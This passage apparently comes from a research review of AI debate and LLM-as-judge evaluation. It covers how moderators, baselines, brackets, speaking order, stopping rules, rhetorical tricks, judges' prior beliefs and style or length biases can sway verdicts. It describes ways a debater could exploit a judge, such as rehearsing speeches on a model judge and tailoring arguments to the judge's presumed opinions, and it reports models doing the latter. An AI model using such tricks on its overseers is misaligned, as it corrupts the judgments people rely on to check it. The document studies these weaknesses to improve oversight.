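A Condorcet winner is the surest protection against agenda control, but it leaves the contest open to other kinds of influence. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) analysed committees that repeatedly choose a policy, try it and learn from the results. They asked whether a lobby might regret forcing an early trial of its favourite policy, because the trial changes what the committee learns and therefore what it tries next. This can happen when the order of voting matters, but not when there is always a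 Condorcet winner. In that case, the policy that the lobby displaced still beats every other untried policy, so the committee's next choice must be either that policy or the lobby's favourite. Over any number of periods, the lobby's policy gets at least as many trials as it would have had without the interference.

### Choosing what to investigate

A moderator who cannot influence the order of votes may still choose the questions, and therefore what evidence the judge sees. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this power in 2011. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must disclose the result. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5.

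Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and after a perfect one, the judge convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, or 30 defendants from each group. The judge knows the test's error rate, correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, and convicts all 60. The prosecutor therefore wins with probability 0.6.

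No other investigation would produce more convictions. A judge who reasons correctly must still assign the 100 defendants probabilities that average 0.3. If a share s of them are at 0.5 or higher, the average is at least 0.5 × s, so s can be at most 0.6.

The moderator of a debate about whether a program is unsafe has similar power when choosing which parts of the code the debaters discuss. Searching broadly for suspicious patterns would flag most unsafe programs and many safe ones, while requiring a working attack would clear many unsafe programs. The moderator's choice between these approaches can decide the verdict even if nobody says anything false.

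#### Naive judges and active opponents

The limit of 0.6 no longer holds if the judge does not know how the moderator selected the evidence. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. A single incriminating result raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.63, which is enough to convict. If the moderator secretly runs ten independent tests on each defendant, 92% of defendants will have at least one incriminating result, and the moderator can disclose just one. A judge who understands the test's accuracy but is unaware of the other nine tests will then convict. If the judge knew about all ten, he would put the probability of guilt at only 0.32 and acquit.

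Opponents who can raise their own points reduce the moderator's power. In the prosecutor's example, the defence could answer each incriminating result with a perfect investigation, which would clear 30 of the 60 defendants and leave only the guilty. As long as the judge is unsure, the losing side can gain from another test, so the contest settles only when the judge knows the truth.

AI debate relies on this process, but it works only if the losing side knows which test to ask for and can carry it out, and if the moderator allows the result to be heard. A moderator who can rule a point irrelevant or say that time has run out regains much of the power that the opponent took away.

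### Brackets and baselines

The cycle in the opening example came from three people with different tastes, but a single AI judge can also produce one. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures the share of all possible trios of answers in which the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of trios, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

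In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier work has consistently found cycles to be common, especially with weaker judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their win rates against a fixed opponent. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three competing models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21 to 23% of instructions in every case, which is little better than chance.

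A bias towards the answer in a particular position, first or second, caused some of the cycles. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44%. Some cycles remained even when all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are of similar quality. For instance, a judge could prefer X to Y for its accuracy, Y to Z for its clarity, and Z to X for its detail.

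These cycles largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. *Game Arena* (2026) analyzed matches between eight models at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which the rules determine the winner. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full data contained none. Many cycles in small contests must therefore be noise. A moderator can't exploit that noise in advance, but one who sees the results first could still choose which results to publish.

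#### The choice of baseline

Even without cycles, a ranking can depend on the baseline, the fixed opponent that every model faces. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, including of its own answers, it tied with GPT-4o head to head. Against Claude 3 Opus, however, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. An organiser who used Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would therefore have ranked GPT-4-Turbo above GPT-4o despite their tie. The gap in win rates is 0.19 in log-odds, or about 33 rating points, which is nearly as large as the tilt of 0.2 in the formula for a judge's verdicts.

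Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Between any two baselines, 61% kept their rank on average. Comparing every pair of models instead raised the ranking's agreement with human votes from 82.1% to 86.3%, measured by Kendall's correlation after adjusting for answer length. For 20 models, this takes 190 pairings, while a single baseline takes 19. Matching each new model against only about log₂(M) of the M models already ranked gave almost the same results with fewer pairings.

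The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared 22 baselines using five judges, 750 prompts and more than 850,000 verdicts. Replacing the worst baseline with the best improved agreement with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When every model was compared with every other, replacing the worst judge with the best improved agreement by 0.18.

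The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts were no help in comparing the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with o3 as the baseline, it would take 1,372 prompts to distinguish two models when one should win 55% of the decisive comparisons. That is almost twice as many prompts as the benchmark contains. The effect is mostly noise rather than bias, but an organiser who wants to hide a rival's small lead can exploit it by choosing a baseline that beats both models on most prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a baseline of middling ability and reporting the share of comparisons that distinguish between models.

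#### The draw in a knockout

Knockout tournaments need even fewer matches but give more power to whoever draws the bracket. In a random draw with eight entrants, the two best have a three in seven chance of landing in the same half, which means they can't both reach the final. If the tournament ranks entrants by how many rounds they survive, the second-best could finish anywhere from second to joint last, depending on the draw.

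Cycles allow an organiser to go further and choose the champion. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) describes research on when an organiser who knows how every match would end can draw a bracket that a particular player will win. In general, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This does little to protect small contests, because eight entrants allow only 315 different brackets and a computer can try them all. However, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026) implies, a favourite that belongs to no cycle can win only if nobody beats it. Any player who beats one of the favourite's conquerors would also beat the favourite, so the conquerors can be knocked out only by each other, and at least one survives to meet the favourite.

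Real tournaments restrict the draw by seeding, which keeps the strongest players apart in the early rounds. AI developers do the same when they use a model to judge knockouts. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks an AI agent's attempts at a task in order to train it. It seeds the attempts by comparing each one with a baseline, then pairs the highest seed with the lowest. This takes 2(N − 1) comparisons for N attempts, instead of the N(N − 1)/2 needed to compare every pair. *SEAL* (2026) found that seeding brings the ranking closer to the one produced by comparing every pair. On four benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 to 0.93 with a flat bracket and 0.83 to 1.00 with a seeded one. But seeding also shifts some of the power over the result from the draw to whoever controls the seeds, and in *ArenaRL* any quirk of the baseline affects the seeds.

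### Who speaks first

In many systems that use several AI models to answer a question, the models speak one after another, and each sees what the others have said. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested whether speaking order changes the answer. In each debate, one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. No model was assigned a side to defend, and there was no outside judge.

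Xu, Hooi and Qiao ran ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, once with the stronger model first and once with it last. They also asked each model for its answer before the debate. They measured influence on the questions where the stronger and weaker models initially disagreed and the group adopted one of their two answers.

| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
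|---|---|---|
| Disagreements won by the stronger model | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group's accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first was worth 21 percentage points to the stronger model. The swap-test formula puts this effect at about 0.51 in log-odds, or 89 rating points. The stronger model's advantage in ability, minus whatever it lost by being outnumbered, was 0.87 in log-odds. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different pairs of models. Speaking first affected influence more when the models were closer in ability.

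Accuracy fell much less, by 2.3 points, and both orders did better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%. About 45% of the questions counted towards the measure of influence, so changing the order altered the balance between the two sides on roughly 9 questions in 100. Accuracy changed less than that, presumably because the weaker models were sometimes right and sometimes both answers were wrong. An organiser who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss most of the order's effect on the balance between the sides.

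Speaking first is probably an advantage because the models agree readily. Only the first speaker in the first round answers without seeing another answer, and later speakers tend to adjust to what they have seen. Xu, Hooi and Qiao found support for this when the stronger model spoke last. Telling it to be less agreeable raised its share of disagreements won by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points, while telling it to be more agreeable lowered them by 11.1 and 5.1 points. When they told the stronger model to be less agreeable and the weaker models to be agreeable, the stronger model won more often than when only its own instructions changed, but the group was less accurate, apparently because the weaker models had stopped raising useful objections.

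A contest between opponents with no reason to agree may favour the other seat, as Irving and colleagues' digit game did. Xu, Hooi and Qiao also cite an experiment in which views the models had formed independently had more influence when placed later in the models' instructions. No seat is best in every format, so a moderator can't make the order fair by always giving the weaker contestant the supposedly better seat. A swap test would measure the advantage in the format being used, and simultaneous turns would avoid giving either side the first word.

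### When to stop

A moderator who chooses when a debate ends can favour one side, because the lead can change during the debate. Suppose two equally good debaters argue for up to five rounds, and each round moves the judge one step towards one side or the other with equal probability. If the debate always lasts five rounds, each debater wins half the time. But if the moderator ends it as soon as the debater they favour is ahead, that debater wins 69% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 137 rating points. The moderator does this without changing the arguments, and every verdict is correct about who was ahead when the debate stopped.

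A judge who weighs the evidence correctly limits the moderator's power to choose when to stop, just as such a judge limits the power to choose an investigation. Further evidence doesn't change this judge's probability on average. If the judge starts by giving the moderator's preferred answer a probability of 0.3 and must reach 0.5 to rule for it, the chance of ever reaching 0.5 is at most 0.6, however long the moderator waits. This limit doesn't hold if the judge overreacts to the latest speech, and a patient moderator will then eventually find a good moment to stop.

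AI moderators already decide when to stop a debate. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two debaters' latest answers after each round and either continue the debate, for up to five rounds, or stop and give a final answer. They rewarded it for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, for continuing when neither did, and for getting the final answer right. They trained it on 500 school mathematics problems and 500 general-knowledge questions, then tested it on five benchmarks.

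When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, served as both debaters and the moderator, the trained moderator was 2.2 to 9.0 percentage points more accurate on all five benchmarks than an untrained model acting as judge. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the moderator scored 67.2%, up from 61.6% before training. It improved mainly by recognising correct answers more often. On the 500 MMLU questions, the untrained moderator rejected a debater's correct answer 77 times, compared with 15 times for the trained one.

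Training also made the moderator stop earlier. On MMLU, at least one debater gave the correct answer in 385 debates with the untrained moderator, but in only 351 with the trained one. Hu and colleagues suggest that earlier stopping may explain part of this drop. A moderator that stops early puts a debater who needs several rounds to find or explain the right answer at a disadvantage, even if it treats both debaters alike.

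Giving the decision to stop and the final verdict to different models would make it harder for either model to favour one side. Hu and colleagues separated the two tasks to find out which ability mattered more. Accuracy on MMLU was 62.2% when the trained moderator decided only when to stop and an untrained judge gave the answer, and 63.6% when every debate lasted three rounds and the trained moderator only gave the answer. The trained moderator reached 67.2% when it did both, although a judge trained for the separate role might close some of the gap.

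These accuracy figures can't show whether the moderator is neutral. The two debaters were copies of the same model with no assigned sides, so the moderator had no side to favour consistently. A swap test with assigned sides could compare how often the moderator stops the debate while each side is ahead.

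## How rhetoric and prior beliefs sway the judge of an AI debate

A fixed script removes most of a moderator's power over questions, order and when the debate ends. But a debater can still sway the judge through style of argument or by appealing to what the judge already believes.

Liu and colleagues used detective debates that followed such a script to test the effect of style. For each of four stories, they generated one plain debate and then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in four ways. They made two versions of each rewrite, both for the side accusing the culprit and for the side accusing the innocent suspect, which gave 68 debates in all. Each participant read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

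| Manipulation | What the rewritten side did | Shift toward it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from its opening and asked whether anything outweighed it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
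| Length | Added a second reason with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The shift measures how far verdicts moved toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues coded each debate as +1 if they had rewritten side A's speeches, −1 if they had rewritten side B's and 0 if neither, and estimated how this number changed the odds of a verdict for A. The raw verdicts show the same shift. Side A won 66.9% of the time when its speeches were rewritten and 49.7% when B's were. This 17.2-point gap counts the shift twice, once in each direction, so the shift is 8.6 percentage points.

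The effect does not show up in overall accuracy because half of the rewriting helped the right side and half helped the wrong one. Participants picked the right side 51.4% of the time in the plain debates and 51.5% in the rewritten ones.

Rewriting may have helped one side more than the other, which the average does not show. Side A won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, so rewriting its speeches did not raise its share, while rewriting B's speeches raised B's share by 21 points. However, only 72 participants read the plain debates, and chance could have produced this imbalance.

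None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 72 to 76 participants read debates with each manipulation, so each estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, larger than the average effect of 8.6 points. If every manipulation really had an 8.6-point effect, each would have had about a one in three chance of reaching significance, and there would have been about a one in five chance that none did. The data also can't show which manipulation works best. Measuring each effect as precisely as the average would take about 300 participants per manipulation.

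### What the detective debates measured

Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. In the most extreme case, jargon reduced the number of correct verdicts from five out of six to none. This filter favours speeches that are persuasive for any reason, so part of the shift may come from better arguments rather than the intended trick. The clearest example is the longer speeches, which contained an extra relevant reason that ought to sway a careful judge. The researchers could have measured how much the filter contributes by also rewriting speeches in a plain style and filtering them in the same way.

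The filtered debates are still informative about a debater that would do anything to win, since it could rehearse its speeches on a model judge and deliver only those that worked. The experiment provides much less evidence about how often ordinary debates contain effective tricks.

A more serious limitation is that the opposing side never answered the tricks. Its speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so it could not expose a false dilemma or explain the jargon. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on such replies. The experiment therefore measures the effect of unchallenged rhetoric.

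The judges rarely spotted the tricks. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of the first group identified the rewritten side. Those who did had voted for that side less often than the other participants (48% against 63%), and Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led them to discount the argument. The reverse is also plausible, because participants were asked about bias after voting, and people may find fault with a side they have already rejected. Participants who said they were familiar with the trick used were no better at resisting it.

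Speaking order may have mattered more than the rewriting. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. By the swap-test formula, the advantage of speaking first was about 0.45 in log-odds, or nearly 80 rating points, and the advantage of being right was less than 0.1. But no story ran in both orders, as a true swap test requires, so some of the gap could come from differences between the stories.

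### Judges who start with a belief

The participants in Liu and colleagues' study knew nothing about the case until the debate began. But many judges will already have an opinion on the subject, and Carro and colleagues measured how debate affects that opinion.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople follow closely, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The answer showed whether the participant started with a true or false belief. If one group was too large, the researchers randomly removed some of its members.

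Participants then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that the government only funded research and gave up. Participants stated their confidence, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 80 who questioned a single consultant instead, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points for those who read a debate.

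The consultancy group started ten points ahead, so the two groups finished only nine points apart, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. The stronger evidence for debate is that most people who changed their minds moved toward the truth.

#### Model judges

AI judges gave mixed results on the same questions. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three other commercial models changed by about three points or less. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27% when it came second.

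The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed each judge to start from a true or a false general belief. We can apply the swap-test formula here by treating a true belief as the favourable seat and a false one as the unfavourable seat. The formula then gives the pull of the starting belief and of the truth, both in log-odds. The table shows the results for the people and three of the models, before and after each protocol.

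| Judge and protocol | Accuracy from a true belief | Accuracy from a false belief | Pull of the belief | Pull of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 0.93 → 0.54 | −0.45 → 0.32 |
| People, consultancy | 60% → 58% | 38% → 34% | 0.47 → 0.49 | −0.04 → −0.16 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 1.86 → 1.97 | 0.32 → 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 1.73 → 4.06 | 0.12 → 1.22 |
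| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 2.13 → 2.54 | 0.24 → 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 2.27 → 1.21 | 0.18 → −0.11 |

Debate made people's judgments depend less on their starting beliefs and more on the truth, although people who started with a false belief still did worse than chance. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the judges, debate strengthened the effect of the starting belief. Judges with a true belief corrected their mistakes, while judges with a false one abandoned some of their correct answers. Debate made GPT-4o respond more to the truth, but its assigned belief influenced it about as much as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved when it started with a false belief, with accuracy rising from 4% to 20%.

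A protocol can reduce the influence of a judge's prior beliefs without making the judge more accurate. Consultancy nearly halved the influence of Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief but did not improve its accuracy, probably because the judge deferred to a consultant who was wrong half the time.

These figures are rough. Each human group had fewer than 50 people, and neither debate group's improvement was significant on its own. GPT-5.2's final pull of 4.06 depends on a single wrong verdict among the 198 it gave when assigned a true belief. Telling a model to believe something is also a poor substitute for actual belief. The models were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a judge that kept its assigned view may have given more weight to the first part of that instruction.

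### Strong views on a controversial subject

Opinions about unfamiliar technology are probably weak and easy to change. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had firm views. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles, and the debaters and consultants all had reference sources to cite.

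Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by seven points, while consultancy lowered that of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Sceptics were 5 points more accurate after debates, but this difference was not statistically significant.

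Mainstream judges did badly in consultancies because they trusted the consultant too much. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 61% of mainstream judges switched, compared with 39% of sceptics. The sceptics' general distrust of authority gave them some protection against a bad adviser.

It is less clear whether debate corrected the errors that people's views had caused. The two camps began almost equally accurate, at 64% and 62%, so a person's camp barely predicted whether they would be wrong about a given claim. A strong believer in masks might well reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

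A judge's confidence in the particular claim is a more direct measure of a strong prior. Among judges who were wrong but at least 70% confident, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be chance. Among equally confident judges who were right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. For confident judges, debate was therefore better at protecting correct beliefs, but there is no sign that it was better at correcting mistaken ones.

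Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

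The judge's beliefs can also affect which debater seems persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four models for their opinions on each question several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's opinion stayed the same. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

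All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own opinion. Carro and colleagues think this supports the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge gave the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that it had opinions of its own. It was trained similarly to the debaters, so it probably shared many of their opinions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the debaters did better because lying is harder or because the judge already agreed with them.

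A second comparison gives some support to the idea that the judge's opinions influenced the verdicts. GPT-5 compared individual arguments with the writing model's identity and opinions hidden. It rated the arguments that models wrote against their own opinions as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If those arguments were better and still lost more often, something other than their quality must have influenced the verdicts. However, GPT-5 may also be biased, and better individual arguments do not necessarily make a whole debate more convincing.

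When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to disagree with a model's opinion, the model often defended the judge's presumed view instead. It rarely changed sides when it was given no information about the judge. The real judge did not have the personality described, so the experiment does not show that this strategy works. Assigning sides prevents a debater from choosing the side the judge seems to favor, but the debater can still tailor its arguments to the judge.

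In the version with alternating speeches, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants apparently favoured the first.

### Whether debate corrects bias or exploits it

A debate can make a judge more accurate overall and still reward rhetoric. The evidence can be read as showing that debate corrects biased judges or that it gives bias another way to influence them, and the experiments support both readings because they made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues in their 2026 experiments, compared judges before and after a debate, and debate with consultancy. Liu and colleagues compared rewritten debates with plain ones. They did not record what judges thought beforehand or give the same tricks to a consultant, who could have used them unopposed.

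Liu and colleagues' estimate of the shift, about 0.37 in log-odds, allows a rough comparison of the two effects. If only the wrong side used such tricks, and they worked as well as in the detective debates, the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' judges after a debate would fall from 70% to 62%, slightly below where they started. The accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human judges would fall from 58% to 49%, still above their original 41%. If both sides used the tricks equally well, the shifts would cancel out.

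The harm therefore depends on whether the wrong side uses these tricks more often or more effectively. Liu and colleagues could not test this because they gave the tricks to each side equally often. An honest debater who refuses to use a fallacy would be at a disadvantage against one who uses it, unless exposing the fallacy wins back the votes. The evidence that debate corrects people's errors is stronger than the evidence that it adds to them, but it comes from debaters who were not specifically told to exploit the judge's biases.

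Differences in what the judge knew explain some of the other disagreements. Debate seems to help most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The human judges in both studies of prior beliefs lacked many of the relevant facts, while the commercial models already knew most of them. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the model judges could not read the text under discussion, so they started near chance and debate improved their accuracy substantially. Ethan Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

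But a large information gap between debaters and judges is not enough for accurate verdicts. Judges also need a way to recognise which fact is decisive. Liu and colleagues' judges had never seen the stories, yet they did barely better than chance after the plain debates. Both debaters had the same facts and offered competing interpretations, and the innocent suspects looked guilty. In a story about a stolen necklace, the decisive clue was the marks that high heels had left in a carpet. Of the participants who explained their verdict, those who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for the others.

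The judge's ability also matters, but not in a simple way. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported in 2024 that, when judge and debaters had the same information, debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The failures of the small open models fit this pattern, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters. Yet GPT-5.2 improved, even though it is newer and was presumably at least as close to the debaters in ability. People also improved, though they presumably knew far less than the debaters. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study differed in more than ability, so the results can't show what gap in ability between judge and debaters is best.

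An organiser can use judges' confidence to identify unreliable verdicts in some tasks but not others. In Carro and colleagues' factual debates, including those whose judges went on to deliberate in groups, keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. In the detective-story debates, the most confident participants were right less than half the time.

None of these experiments tested the tricks on judges whose beliefs were already known. A direct test would record each judge's opinion before the debate, let only the debater defending the wrong answer use the tricks, and compare debates where the opponent can respond to them with debates where the opponent can't. Letting a consultant use the same tricks would then show whether debate protects judges against them at all.

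## Automated graders: bias from answer order, length and style

In many contests between AI systems, two systems separately answer the same question, without debating each other, and a language model grader picks the answer it judges better. The order, length and appearance of the answers may still affect its choice.

A typical grading prompt contains the question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions, which may include a rubric (a list of criteria such as accuracy, relevance and clarity). The grader writes a short explanation and gives a verdict of A, B or tie. A program repeats this for every question and combines the verdicts into a win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win. AlpacaEval 2.0, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it, does this for 805 prompts.

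A grader can also read one answer at a time and give it a score, say from 1 to 5. This removes the effect of answer order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores still depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues established the practice of using language models as graders in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human verdicts on the answers. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but the graders also tended to favour answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers.

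### Measuring each bias

The simplest measure of order bias is the reversal rate, the share of verdicts that change when the two answers exchange places. For length and style, a researcher writes two versions of one answer and sees which version wins:

- reversal rate = pairs whose winner changes / all pairs
- length bias = P(longer version wins) − P(shorter version wins), with the same content
- style bias = P(formatted version wins) − P(plain version wins), with the same wording

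The last two scores run from −1 to 1, and a neutral grader scores 0.

Suppose a grader compares answers from systems X and Y to 100 questions, once with X's answer first and once with Y's first, and never calls a tie.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X wins both times | 40 |
| Y wins both times | 30 |
| The first answer wins both times | 24 |
| The second answer wins both times | 6 |

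The reversal rate is 30%. X wins 64 of 100 comparisons when its answer comes first and 46 of 100 when it comes second, so an organiser who always put X first would report a win rate of 64% instead of 55%, the average across both orders.

Not all 30 reversals are due to order. Noise favours each answer equally often, so if it explains the 6 reversals towards the second answer, it probably also explains about 6 of the 24 towards the first. That would leave 18 due to order. We can check this estimate by repeating the test without exchanging the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) does this with 15 graders and subtracts the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change on exchange. If repetition changed 12 verdicts in our example, the difference would also be 30 − 12 = 18.

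The grader is consistent on the other 70 pairs, favouring X by 40 to 30. The swap-test formula puts X's lead at 0.21 in log-odds and the advantage of the first position at 0.37, so order affected each verdict more than the difference between the systems did. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to graders that can call ties. It also proves that if a grader is forced to choose between A and B, the number of pairs that were really tied cannot be recovered from its verdicts.

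### Style, length and order in five graders

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured all three biases in tests run from April to June 2025. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote pairs of answers that an unbiased grader should call a tie. One pair had the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose. Another had a short answer and an expansion, on average 2.8 times as long, that was meant to add no new facts. A third had two identical answers, to test for order bias. Soumik also cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, to test whether graders recognised the full version as more complete.

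| Grader | Style bias | Length bias | Preferred the complete answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Order bias was at most 0.04 for every grader, but style bias was much larger. If a grader never calls a tie, a style bias of 0.10 means the formatted version wins 55% of the time. This corresponds to a tilt of 0.2 in the earlier formula, or a lead of 35 rating points. A style bias of 0.76 means the formatted version wins 88% of the time, a lead of about 346 points.

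The length results are less certain. With 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could be chance. Other evidence confirms that length bias can favour either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers for use in training, on school mathematics problems. One based on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. For a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 56% and 81%. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by subtracting the accuracy for concise correct answers from the accuracy for wordy ones, which gives +34 points for the first model and −25 for the second.

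*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 graders, including all five of Soumik's. The study correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict, and no correlation reached 0.011. But the answers also differ in quality, so a grader could have no overall preference for long answers and still reward padding when two answers are otherwise similar. The correlations are also suspiciously small, since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons. Soumik's test holds the content fixed, so it is more informative about a contestant that pads its answers.

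### Where order still matters

Soumik's figure for order bias, measured on identical answers, probably understates the problem, because a grader that detects the match can call a tie. Soumik also had the graders judge 400 real pairs from MT-Bench in both orders, and counted any disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, and the other graders' ties rose by 8 to 13 points. Some of these disagreements must be noise, but the order of real answers clearly affects more verdicts than the order of identical ones.

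Norman and colleagues' graders differed widely in how strongly they favoured one answer position. On MT-Bench, one position won 50.4% of the verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, 58% from GPT-5.4, 62.5% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69% from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable graders, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on identical prompts, so an organiser who checked only repeatability would have thought it excellent despite its position bias.

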